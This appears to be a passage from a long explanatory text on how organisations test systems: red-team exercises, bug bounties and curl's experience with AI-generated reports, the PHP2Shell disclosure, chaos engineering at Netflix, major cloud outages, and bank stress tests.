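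Only a few managers, often called the control team, know about the exercise. They don't tell the bank's security staff, to see whether they notice an intruder. Defenders who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, and this test awareness would spoil the result. But secrecy also causes trouble when it excludes someone who needs to know. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to try to break into courthouses. Nobody had told the sheriff of Dallas County, who arrested two of the testers at the courthouse there. They spent the night in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors dropped a few months later.

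Before the attack, a threat intelligence team studies which criminals target banks like this one and how they work, so that the red team can imitate them. The attack can last for months. If the red team gets stuck, the control team may let it past one barrier to find out what lies beyond. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders compare their records of what happened and when, and often replay some of the steps together. The bank makes repairs, and a retest checks whether they work.

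A penetration test is narrower. The testers examine one system, such as a new banking app, and list as many weaknesses as they can in a few days or weeks. The people who run the system usually know about the test. A red team needs only one route to its objective, so it may leave most weaknesses unlisted. A penetration test is therefore better value for a new app, while a red team is more useful to an organisation that has already dealt with the obvious weaknesses and wants to know how its staff would cope with an intruder.

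### What red teams have found

In June 1997 the US military held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, in which a team from the National Security Agency attacked the Defense Department's networks without warning. The team could use only publicly available equipment and software. According to *Dark Territory*, a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), the organisers had allowed two weeks for the attack but ended it after four days because the team had already got into so much. Even so, the Pentagon did not set up its first joint task force for defending its networks until December 1998, after a real attack that February in which teenagers broke into military computers.

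Airport screening did no better. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The department reassigned the screening agency's acting head and ordered retraining for its officers. Two years later, ABC reported that screeners in a new round had failed about 80% of the time. That is still a very high failure rate, though the two rounds may not have been equally difficult.

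An earlier head of the agency had described such testers as "super terrorists" because they knew the screening procedures so well. That knowledge did give them an advantage over an ordinary criminal, but a patient group could learn a lot by watching checkpoints or recruiting someone who works at one.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes accounts of some of its red-team exercises without naming the organisations tested. In 2022 its red team broke into a large company that runs critical infrastructure. The company's defences were fairly mature, but its staff didn't detect the team even when the team acted conspicuously to provoke a response. In 2023 another CISA team stayed inside a federal agency unnoticed for about five months. The team had got in through a server that lacked an available security update. It told its contacts at the agency straight away,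 but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update and didn't check properly whether anyone else had already broken in the same way.

In a third case, which CISA published in November 2024, the team got in through a back door that another company had left behind after an earlier security assessment. The organisation's own security staff had also found a weakness, but its leaders gave it low priority because they underestimated how likely an attacker was to use it.

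Bank supervisors have made exercises like these routine. The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common set of rules for such tests. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial institutions selected by their supervisors must undergo one of these tests on their live systems at least every three years. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST findings mostly describe basic problems, such as weak passwords, missing updates and poor monitoring. They don't give a success rate for the attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether banks are getting harder to break into.

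### Why a successful attack tells more than a failed one

A red team that reaches its objective has shown that a route exists and can demonstrate each step. If the team fails, the defences may be good, or the team may have been unskilled, short of time or too restricted by the rules. CISA's 2022 exercise included both kinds of failure. A login check stopped the team from reaching one sensitive system, which is evidence that the check works. The team also had a workable plan to reach a second system but ran out of time. A report that listed only the outcomes would make the two systems look equally safe.

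Statistics can't show that a system is secure just because a red team failed to break it. If the airport screeners had caught all 70 testers, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their failure rate at about 4%. But, as with fuzzing, that bound wouldn't apply to attackers who search for the one method that works.

Even when a red team succeeds, the exercise doesn't show how likely a real attack is or how many other routes exist. If the control team let the attackers past a barrier, the exercise also doesn't show that they could have got past it without help.

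### How a bounty works

An organisation that offers a bounty publishes its scope (the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for) and its prices. Someone then has to triage the reports by reproducing each problem, rejecting those that aren't real, matching duplicates and judging how serious the rest are. Developers fix the flaws, and the organisation usually announces each one only when its fix is ready.

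Stenberg's team at curl, the data-transfer program, ran a bug bounty from 2019 until January 2026. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* lists rewards of roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. At the time of those figures, curl had received 477 reports, confirmed 73 (about 15%) and paid out $84,260. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), someone on the seven-person security team usually replied to a report within an hour. If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity and wrote a first fix together. The flaw then got a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, developers who have prepared a fix in private add it to the public code no more than 48 hours before releasing it, because anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw.

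The best early evidence on whether bounties are good value for money comes from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Bounties accounted for roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in each browser. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security specialist, who would probably have found far fewer flaws. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid from $500 to about $10,000, depending on the flaw. The chance of a large reward may have attracted more people to Chrome, but the browsers differed in too many other ways to be sure.

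The US Defense Department ran a bug bounty called Hack the Pentagon in the spring of 2016. More than 1,400 people registered and sent in almost 1,200 reports, of which 138 described valid flaws that nobody had reported before. The program cost about $150,000, or $1,100 per flaw. The defence secretary, Ash Carter, said that hiring a company to do the same would have cost over $1 million. But the bounty covered only five public websites, and participants weren't allowed to test the far more important systems that Eligible Receiver had reached.

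Bounties tend to turn up fewer flaws over time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same software falls quickly, and that organisations can hardly raise rewards fast enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet. A drop in reports may mean that the software has few flaws left, or that the people who were good at finding them have gone elsewhere.

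### Estimating what two teams missed

A better way to estimate the remaining flaws is to compare the findings of two teams that search separately, as with the two hospital FMEAs. Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. Team A found a third of team B's faults, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total:

$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60$$

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different faults, so about 30 are still unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

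The estimate is rough because the teams found so few of the same faults. One more shared fault would lower the total to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75. The larger problem is that some faults are harder to find than others, which can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are 120 faults, 20 easy and 100 hard. Team A finds 10 of each, and Team B finds 10 easy ones and 5 hard ones. By chance they would share about five of the easy faults and probably no more than one of the hard ones. The formula would still give a total of about 60, implying that about 30 faults remain unfound, when the actual number is about 90.

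The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work between them, they will find few of the same faults, even if together they have found nearly all of them.

In a bounty, the overlap consists of duplicate reports. Organisations usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later finders go unpaid, and the people doing triage have to read about the same flaw again. But counting the duplicates is useful, because if three strangers report the same flaw in a month, an attacker could probably find it too.

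### What happened when curl stopped paying

Bounty programs rely on reports taking much more effort to write than to check, and AI has made them easier to write than to check. According to Stenberg's figures, as quoted by the website coclaw, only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 up to early July were real vulnerabilities, and each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every real vulnerability, a much larger burden than the reward itself.

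Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. According to the news site LWN, curl added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming worked a little, but banning people didn't help because they could open new accounts the next day.

After ending the bounty, curl moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes a later post by Stenberg, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities then recovered to 15–16%, while the number of reports doubled.

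In an online poll by Stenberg, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same change, so taking away the money may not be what got rid of the junk. AI tools had improved over those months, which probably explains much of the change. The rise in reports does show that plenty of people will look for flaws in a famous program without being paid.

Even when reports are good, someone has to read them. In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month so that its maintainers could have a holiday. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) thought this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The problem had worsened by October, when Stenberg's weekly email of the 24th mentioned about ten new reports a day, compared with three or four a week a year earlier.

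Two days later, curl began handling all flaws of low or medium severity in public. Over the previous few years, the team had been able to tell quickly that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. Stenberg admits that the new policy doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix reaches users. The hope is that more people will share the work, and the record number of new contributors to curl in 2026 is a sign that this is happening. Curl can't just ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to assign a CVE number to a real one, someone else will assign it.

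Reports are still arriving in large numbers. In November, curl assessed 45 findings from an AI scanner and, Stenberg reports, confirmed 11% as vulnerabilities. Most of the others were ordinary bugs, but one came with a suggested fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 December 2026 that another 25 had arrived early that month, just before a release, and that the team had put them off until afterwards.

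### The race to repair PHP

Curl still keeps serious flaws private, as do most other projects. Under an arrangement called coordinated disclosure, the organisation and the finder agree to say nothing until a fix is ready. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, strained this arrangement in October 2026. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could under certain conditions let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in.

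The first signs of one of them had appeared two years earlier. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. According to CIRCL's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, it concentrated on the most critical parts of the code because there wasn't enough money to cover everything. While fixing a fault Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed that PHP could mishandle memory if memory ran out at the wrong moment. Nobody could show a way to exploit this. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team worked out several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which funds much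 of PHP's development, calls the delay a "structural failure".

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that an attacker could use the fault to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme for auditing open-source software, so the two may have used similar tools. Even so, two discoveries in one day strongly suggested that an attacker might also find the fault.

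The repair took ten weeks, during which the security team also had many other reports to handle. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 published vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October, and 106 reports that the team closed because they were duplicates, did not describe vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced.

PHP's developers gave the repair to large hosting companies and software distributors in advance, so that they could protect their customers as soon as the news came out. This probably prevented a lot of damage, but it also meant that many people knew the secret. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how it got out in the last two days. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. Copies were already circulating when Calif deleted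 it. Then the distributor Chainguard released its repaired version early, which let attackers study the repair while nearly everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of working attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Either way, secrecy was already protecting users less than the developers had hoped.

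The mass break-ins that many people feared didn't come at first. Whittaker gives the coordinated disclosure some of the credit, but also points out that the flaws were hard to exploit. A simpler flaw with the same leaks could have been much worse.

Users also don't always install a repair once it is released. Greig cites a scan that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of which were running versions too old to receive the repair, though the scan didn't check whether those systems were vulnerable. Two days after the October release, someone made another serious PHP flaw public, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that its repair wasn't due until 19 November. That day, PHP's developers released repairs for seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one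 of them existed because the October repair was incomplete.

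## Breaking parts of a running service on purpose, and the outages this missed

Most outages of online services involve no attacker. A server breaks or an engineer releases a faulty update, and the backup that should take over doesn't work. Nobody uses the backup on a normal day, so it can have a latent failure for years. In chaos engineering, engineers make part of a running service fail on purpose and check whether the rest keeps working. The practice became well known through Chaos Monkey, a program that the video-streaming company Netflix wrote around 2010 to switch off its own servers at random.

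### How a chaos experiment works

The engineers first choose a measurement that shows whether the service is healthy, such as how many videos people start each second. They call its normal behaviour the steady state. They predict that the steady state will continue when a particular part of the service breaks. They then break that part for a small share of users and compare those users with a control group.

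*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from Netflix, whose bookmark service records where each viewer stopped watching a film. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch, though they will have to find their place themselves. To test this, a platform called ChAP randomly picks 1% of users for the experimental group and another 1% for the control group. It sets up a few new servers for each group with the same settings as the main ones, then makes every request to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group. Because both groups use new servers, any difference between them should come from the fault.

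ChAP updates its counts of successful and failed video starts every second, and stops the experiment early if the experimental group does much worse. Experiments run only from nine to five on weekdays, when engineers are around to help. Simultaneous experiments can together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Afterwards, software checks whether the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. If people couldn't watch their films, engineers repair the fault and can rerun the experiment.

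Experimenting on a separate copy of the service would be safer for customers. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing about the practice, found that some writers recommend using a copy that resembles the real service as closely as possible, while others argue that copies behave too differently to show much about the real service. The review concludes that experimenting on the real service is generally better if engineers can control the fault.

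### From one server to a whole region

Chaos Monkey tests whether Netflix can survive losing a server. In exercises called Chaos Kong, engineers test whether it can survive losing a region by moving that region's users to the other regions. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), a description of the practice at Netflix, reports that Chaos Monkey ran continuously on weekdays and Chaos Kong once a month. The engineers repeat the tests because they keep changing the service, which makes old results less reliable over time.

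Google has held company-wide disaster drills since 2006. Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, explains that the drills test people and procedures as well as machines. In one kind of scenario, an imaginary earthquake cuts off the company's California headquarters, and staff elsewhere have to keep things running without their colleagues there.

On 20 September 2015, Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose computers Netflix rents, had an outage in one region. Netflix wrote afterwards that it had only brief trouble, and credited its Chaos Kong exercises. AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015) and Darrow's *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (2015) both named Netflix among the customers affected, which is compatible with Netflix's account if the trouble was short. But this is one event, as told by the company that invented the exercises.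 A company with spare capacity in other regions might have done nearly as well without them.

### What the experiments found

Many of the faults ChAP found were badly chosen timeouts. A timeout is how long a program waits for an answer before giving up. Suppose a program has ten threads, and each can wait for one answer at a time. If answers take 0.05 seconds, the program can handle 200 requests a second. If they take 0.95 seconds, it can handle only about ten and has to reject the rest. In one experiment, a delay of about 0.9 seconds used up all the threads this way. The engineers shortened the timeout so that a thread would stop waiting sooner and be free for another request.

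The experiments also revealed that some services mattered more than their owners had thought. Basiri and colleagues, who all worked on the team that built the platform, don't say how many faults it found, so readers can't work out its yield. They are more open about its weaknesses. Someone on the team had to check each apparent fault by hand to rule out false alarms, which was slow and tedious. One broken television that kept producing errors could make a whole group look unhealthy.

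Failures that affect only a small group of users are also hard to detect. If 0.1% of viewers own a particular brand of television and the experiment stops all of them from watching, video starts fall by only 0.1%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

ChAP also missed a fault in a service it had tested. The experiment had made the service return errors, and the rest of Netflix handled them. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in Netflix's internal directory, so other programs couldn't find them. ChAP could imitate only one kind of error at each point, but a service can fail in many ways.

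Few teams at Netflix used ChAP regularly when running it was up to them, so its developers began generating experiments automatically. The generator skips experiments it considers unsafe, such as breaking a service that has no backup. This is sensible because engineers can already predict that failure, but it concentrates the experiments on cases where they expect things to go well.

The automatic experiments break one thing at a time. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, looked for harmful combinations of failures. Starting the Netflix app involved about 100 services, which can fail in 2<sup>100</sup> combinations (about 10<sup>30</sup>). The researchers used request traces, which record the services that helped answer each request. If a request normally uses service A, and a trace shows that service B takes over when A fails,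 the next experiment should break both. In about 200 experiments they found 11 new faults that could have stopped people from watching, or about one for every 18 experiments. That is a high yield, but nobody can try all the remaining combinations to count the faults they missed.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own work. Andrus, for instance, co-founded Gremlin, which sells chaos-engineering software. Even *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, had to include material by practitioners as well as academic papers. Comparing outages at similar companies that do and don't run such experiments would be more persuasive, but companies rarely publish the necessary data.

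The experiments are at least starting to require less human work. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes ChaosEater, in which language models define the steady state, write scripts to check it, and choose which faults to inject. The models inject the faults through an existing tool, so they are still limited to the kinds of fault it can produce.

### One bad file for every machine

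A backup server doesn't help if it receives the same bad file as the main one. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a data file to Windows computers running its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The file required the software to check 21 values, but the software had only 20 and crashed trying to read the missing one. Earlier files and the ones in CrowdStrike's tests accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software had never needed to read it. A bug in the program that checks new files let this one through.

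CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages but sent data files to everyone at once. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, before they could download the replacement. Someone had to go to many of them and delete the file by hand. If a computer's disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, which some organisations kept on servers that had crashed too.

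Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 was similar. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers had added a feature two weeks earlier to the program that checks whether requests are within customers' quotas. They released it region by region, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none happened during the release. Then someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region.

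Engineers used the new code's off switch, but in the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google's status page was also down, which delayed its first message to customers. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google thought it would have caught the fault before release if it had first turned the feature on for internal projects only.

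Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a change in database permissions. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to make a file that helps tell human visitors from bots. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software that read it could take no more than 200. When a file exceeded that limit, the software crashed across the network.

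At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down too. Most customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed. Engineers took about three hours to find the cause and send out an old copy of the file. The backlog of logins then overwhelmed the login system for most of another hour.

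Switching off servers would have revealed none of these faults, because every server worked until it received the bad file. Sending the file to a few machines first would probably have revealed them. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a reason to hurry, since attackers change their methods quickly and the files help to stop them, but the delay could be short. Cloudflare's automatic tests detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customers' traffic. If Cloudflare had first sent each file to 1% of its network and waited five minutes, it would probably have stopped the bad one from spreading further.

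The same weakness soon caused more outages. Cloudflare had another on 5 December 2025, as ThousandEyes noted. Engineers had turned off an internal testing tool through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds, and the new setting exposed an old bug. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Cloudflare cleanup program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses.

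### Recovery tools that failed too

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained that a command run during routine maintenance had disconnected its entire backbone, the network connecting its data centres. The command was meant to measure the backbone's capacity. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it but had a bug.

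Facebook also ran servers for the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to find websites. When one of these servers loses contact with the data centres, it stops advertising itself so that users will go to a healthier one. This helps when one server has a problem, but that day all the servers lost contact and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook.

Engineers couldn't fix the network remotely because it was down, and many of their tools for investigating problems relied on DNS, which was also unavailable. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further.

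Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which it shut down a service, a data centre or a whole region, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. The drills still helped with the restart, because engineers had practised bringing traffic back gradually. A sudden return could have damaged electrical systems and overloaded the servers again.

Experts quoted by Communications of the ACM thought the bug in the audit program mattered less than a design that let one command disconnect everything. Testing for this on the real backbone would be reckless. As a safer drill, the company could block DNS and its own network on a few engineers' laptops and ask them to carry out a recovery. They would quickly learn which tools they could no longer use.

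AWS had a milder form of the same problem during an outage in December 2021 (AWS, 2021). Congestion on an internal network that carried its monitoring, DNS and authorisation systems left engineers without the monitoring data they needed to find out what was congested.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon's largest recent outage began late on 19 October 2025 in northern Virginia and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes how DynamoDB keeps its DNS entries up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that if one fails the others can continue.

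The outage needed an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which it was. It then began working through a list of addresses, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result of that check was now out of date.
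4. The second Enactor, having finished, deleted plans that were much older than its own. One of these was the old plan that had just come into use.

The main address now had no machines behind it, and the mismatch stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to correct it by hand. They identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began.

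The outage continued for nearly twelve more hours. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. A management program keeps a temporary lease on each server and has to renew it every few minutes. It needed DynamoDB to renew the leases, so they ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual computers already running were fine, but the program couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

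When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back in the queue, so the program stayed busy without making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting parts of the program to empty its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

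New computers could now start, but another backlog delayed their network connections. When an automatic health checker couldn't reach a machine, it took the machine out of service, then put it back when a later check succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the health checker, which made it remove more capacity. Engineers noticed at 6:52 and turned off the automatic removals at 9:36, which brought the healthy machines back.

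AWS's page for reporting problems had a backup in another region, and the switch to it worked. But a program that looked up customers' accounts then returned wrong information, and the page locked out legitimate users. The designers had prepared for the program to give no answer, but not for it to give a wrong one. The fault that ChAP missed at Netflix was similar. Engineers had tested one way a service could fail, and it later failed in another.

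Model checking might have found the original timing fault. A chaos experiment that slowed down one Enactor could have found it too, but only if the cleanup also ran at the wrong moment. The lease problem was a better target for a drill, because engineers could have made many leases expire in a test system and timed the recovery. AWS is now building tests for this in addition to its existing large-scale tests.

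### Overload that outlasts its cause

Engineers call a failure like the one with the leases metastable, meaning that the system stays in a bad state after the problem that caused it has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name. The slowdowns from resent requests that Amazon's engineers couldn't predict with TLA+ are also metastable failures.

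Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a user's computer gets no answer within a second, it tries again, up to two more times. The service then freezes briefly. Each request is now sent three times, so the load rises to 2,100 a second. When the service resumes, its queue is so long that users' computers stop waiting before it answers them. They keep retrying, and the load stays at 2,100. To escape, engineers have to add a lot of capacity or let in fewer than about 330 new requests a second until the queue clears.

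An ordinary chaos experiment wouldn't reveal this fault, because it limits failures to a small share of users for safety. If requests failed for 1% of users, their retries would add 14 requests a second, for a total of 714, which the service would easily handle.

The AWS outage that tested Netflix in 2015 was a metastable failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that DynamoDB's storage servers regularly asked a central service for a list of the data they should hold. A popular new feature had made some of these lists so long that preparing them took nearly the maximum time the storage servers allowed. AWS wasn't monitoring their length closely enough to notice.

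At 2:19 a.m. a brief network problem made many storage servers request their lists at once. The central service slowed down, and requests timed out. Servers without a list stopped serving customers and requested it again, which kept the central service overloaded. Servers that the network problem hadn't affected began to drop out of service too. By 2:37 about 55% of customers' requests were failing.

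Engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too busy to accept their commands. At 5:06 they decided to pause the storage servers' requests, which let them add the capacity. Most customers had normal service again at 7:10, almost five hours after the brief network problem.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) reports 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. It attributes at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade to failures of this kind.

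Microsoft's outage of November 2026 also spread through overload, although a software fault kept it going. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*) and cut off millions of people from their email. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect users to its email and other services. The fix had a fault that could make a server with many processor cores seize up under heavy load. Load tests had used only older and weaker machines, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026). The company had released the fix gradually over several weeks, and the fix ran for more than three months without trouble.

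On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated problem, but Microsoft (2026), in its final report, attributed it to planned maintenance. Traffic from the chat service Teams had also moved to the same servers. When American offices reached their busiest hours, servers began to seize up. As designed, the traffic-management system sent their users to healthy servers, which then seized up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If the remaining 20% had carried all the traffic, each would have had five times its normal load.

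Microsoft had divided the gateway into separate units to stop a failure from spreading between regions, but another fault prevented this from working. Engineers took about three hours to work out that missing servers, not extra traffic, were causing the overload. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains why recovery then took so long. Waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as it restarted, and the usual tools for undoing a change were no use because the change was months old. Email couldn't switch to Microsoft's other gateway system because of its scale. Engineers began rolling out a repair about 15 hours after the outage started, and brought the servers back in batches.

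According to Microsoft's final report, the three conditions were within normal limits even in combination. A drill could therefore have reproduced them by removing a seventh of the servers at a busy time. But the barriers between regions didn't work, so such a drill on the real service might have caused the outage it was meant to prevent. Load-testing the newer servers before installing the fix would have been safer.

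### Cheaper tests

These famous outages may not be typical. AWS, for example, promises a public report only when an outage has broad and significant effects. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news stories and companies' own reports to study a wider sample of 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Many of these reports gave no cause. Among the outages with a stated cause, upgrades caused about a sixth, configuration mistakes about a tenth, and overload slightly fewer. Broken servers, which Chaos Monkey imitates, caused far fewer, probably because companies have become good at handling them. The study also found that services with plenty of backups often went down because part of the recovery failed, such as detecting the fault or switching to the backup.

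Some of these faults can be found without experimenting on a live service. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used open-source systems for storing and processing data. In 48 of them, all or most users lost service. In 92% of those 48, the program had detected an error and then handled it badly. Sometimes the code for handling the error was empty, or contained only a note to write it later. The researchers judged that simple tests of this code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48 cases. Almost all of the 198 failures could be reproduced with three or fewer computers.

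They also wrote a program that searches code for three common error-handling mistakes. It would have caught the faults behind over 30% of the worst failures. When they ran it on nine systems, developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) extends this idea by testing error handling in Java programs while they run.

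The 2025 outages at Google and Cloudflare fit this pattern well. In a few minutes, a programmer could have tested Google's code with a blank field, or Cloudflare's with a file of 201 entries. Fuzzing might also have found both faults. Amazon's timing fault and Microsoft's overload would have been much harder to find this way, because they depended on the state of many machines at once.

Drills are most useful for backups that can't be tested on a programmer's computer. On 15 July 2026 the voltage at a Dutch data centre used by Google dropped for three milliseconds. Google Cloud (2026) reported that one of the two backup power systems failed, and that a row of machines then drew too much current to switch to the other power supply. The cooling also stopped because its controller had lost power and the water pumps didn't restart. Building work had made the spare cooling system unavailable.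 The room reached 44°C, and some customers lost service for many hours. One affected team planned to start monthly emergency drills with the data centre's staff.

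## Testing banks against an imagined recession

In a stress test, bank supervisors work out how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and whether it would have enough money left to keep lending. They do this on paper because they can't make 1% of borrowers default to see what happens, the way Netflix engineers can break a service for 1% of viewers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, led the first coordinated test of America's largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis, and European supervisors began theirs the same year.

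Stress tests were in use before the financial crisis, but their record was poor. Hirtle and Lehnert (2014), in *Supervisory Stress Tests*, note that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to hold enough capital to survive a scenario set by Congress, and that credit rating agencies used similar tests. The crisis still revealed large shortfalls at both companies and in many top-rated investments.

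### From a recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. This is the shareholders' money, and losses use it up before they reach depositors. Regulators compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones and many government bonds count as zero. The ratio they watch most closely counts only common equity as capital, because it absorbs losses first.

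Supervisors first choose a scenario for how unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other conditions would change over about two years. They combine it with detailed data on each bank's loans and investments to project the bank's losses and income. From these they calculate its capital ratio in each quarter and note the lowest. They then usually publish the results and require weak banks to act on them.

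Suppose a bank has 12 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 12%. In the scenario it loses 6 on bad loans and earns 3 from its ordinary business:

$$12 - 6 + 3 = 9$$

The bank's ratio falls three percentage points to 9%, assuming its risk-weighted assets stay at 100. If a bank could choose its own assumption, it could improve its ratio by planning to lend less in a recession, which supervisors want to avoid.

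In the United States, the drop in a bank's capital ratio during the imagined recession helps determine how much capital the bank needs in normal times. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) add four quarters of planned dividends, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, to this drop to get the bank's stress capital buffer, which can't be lower than 2.5%. If the drop is 3 percentage points and the dividends come to 0.5, the buffer is 3.5%. Adding the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank brings the requirement to 8%, and the most important global banks also have to add a surcharge.

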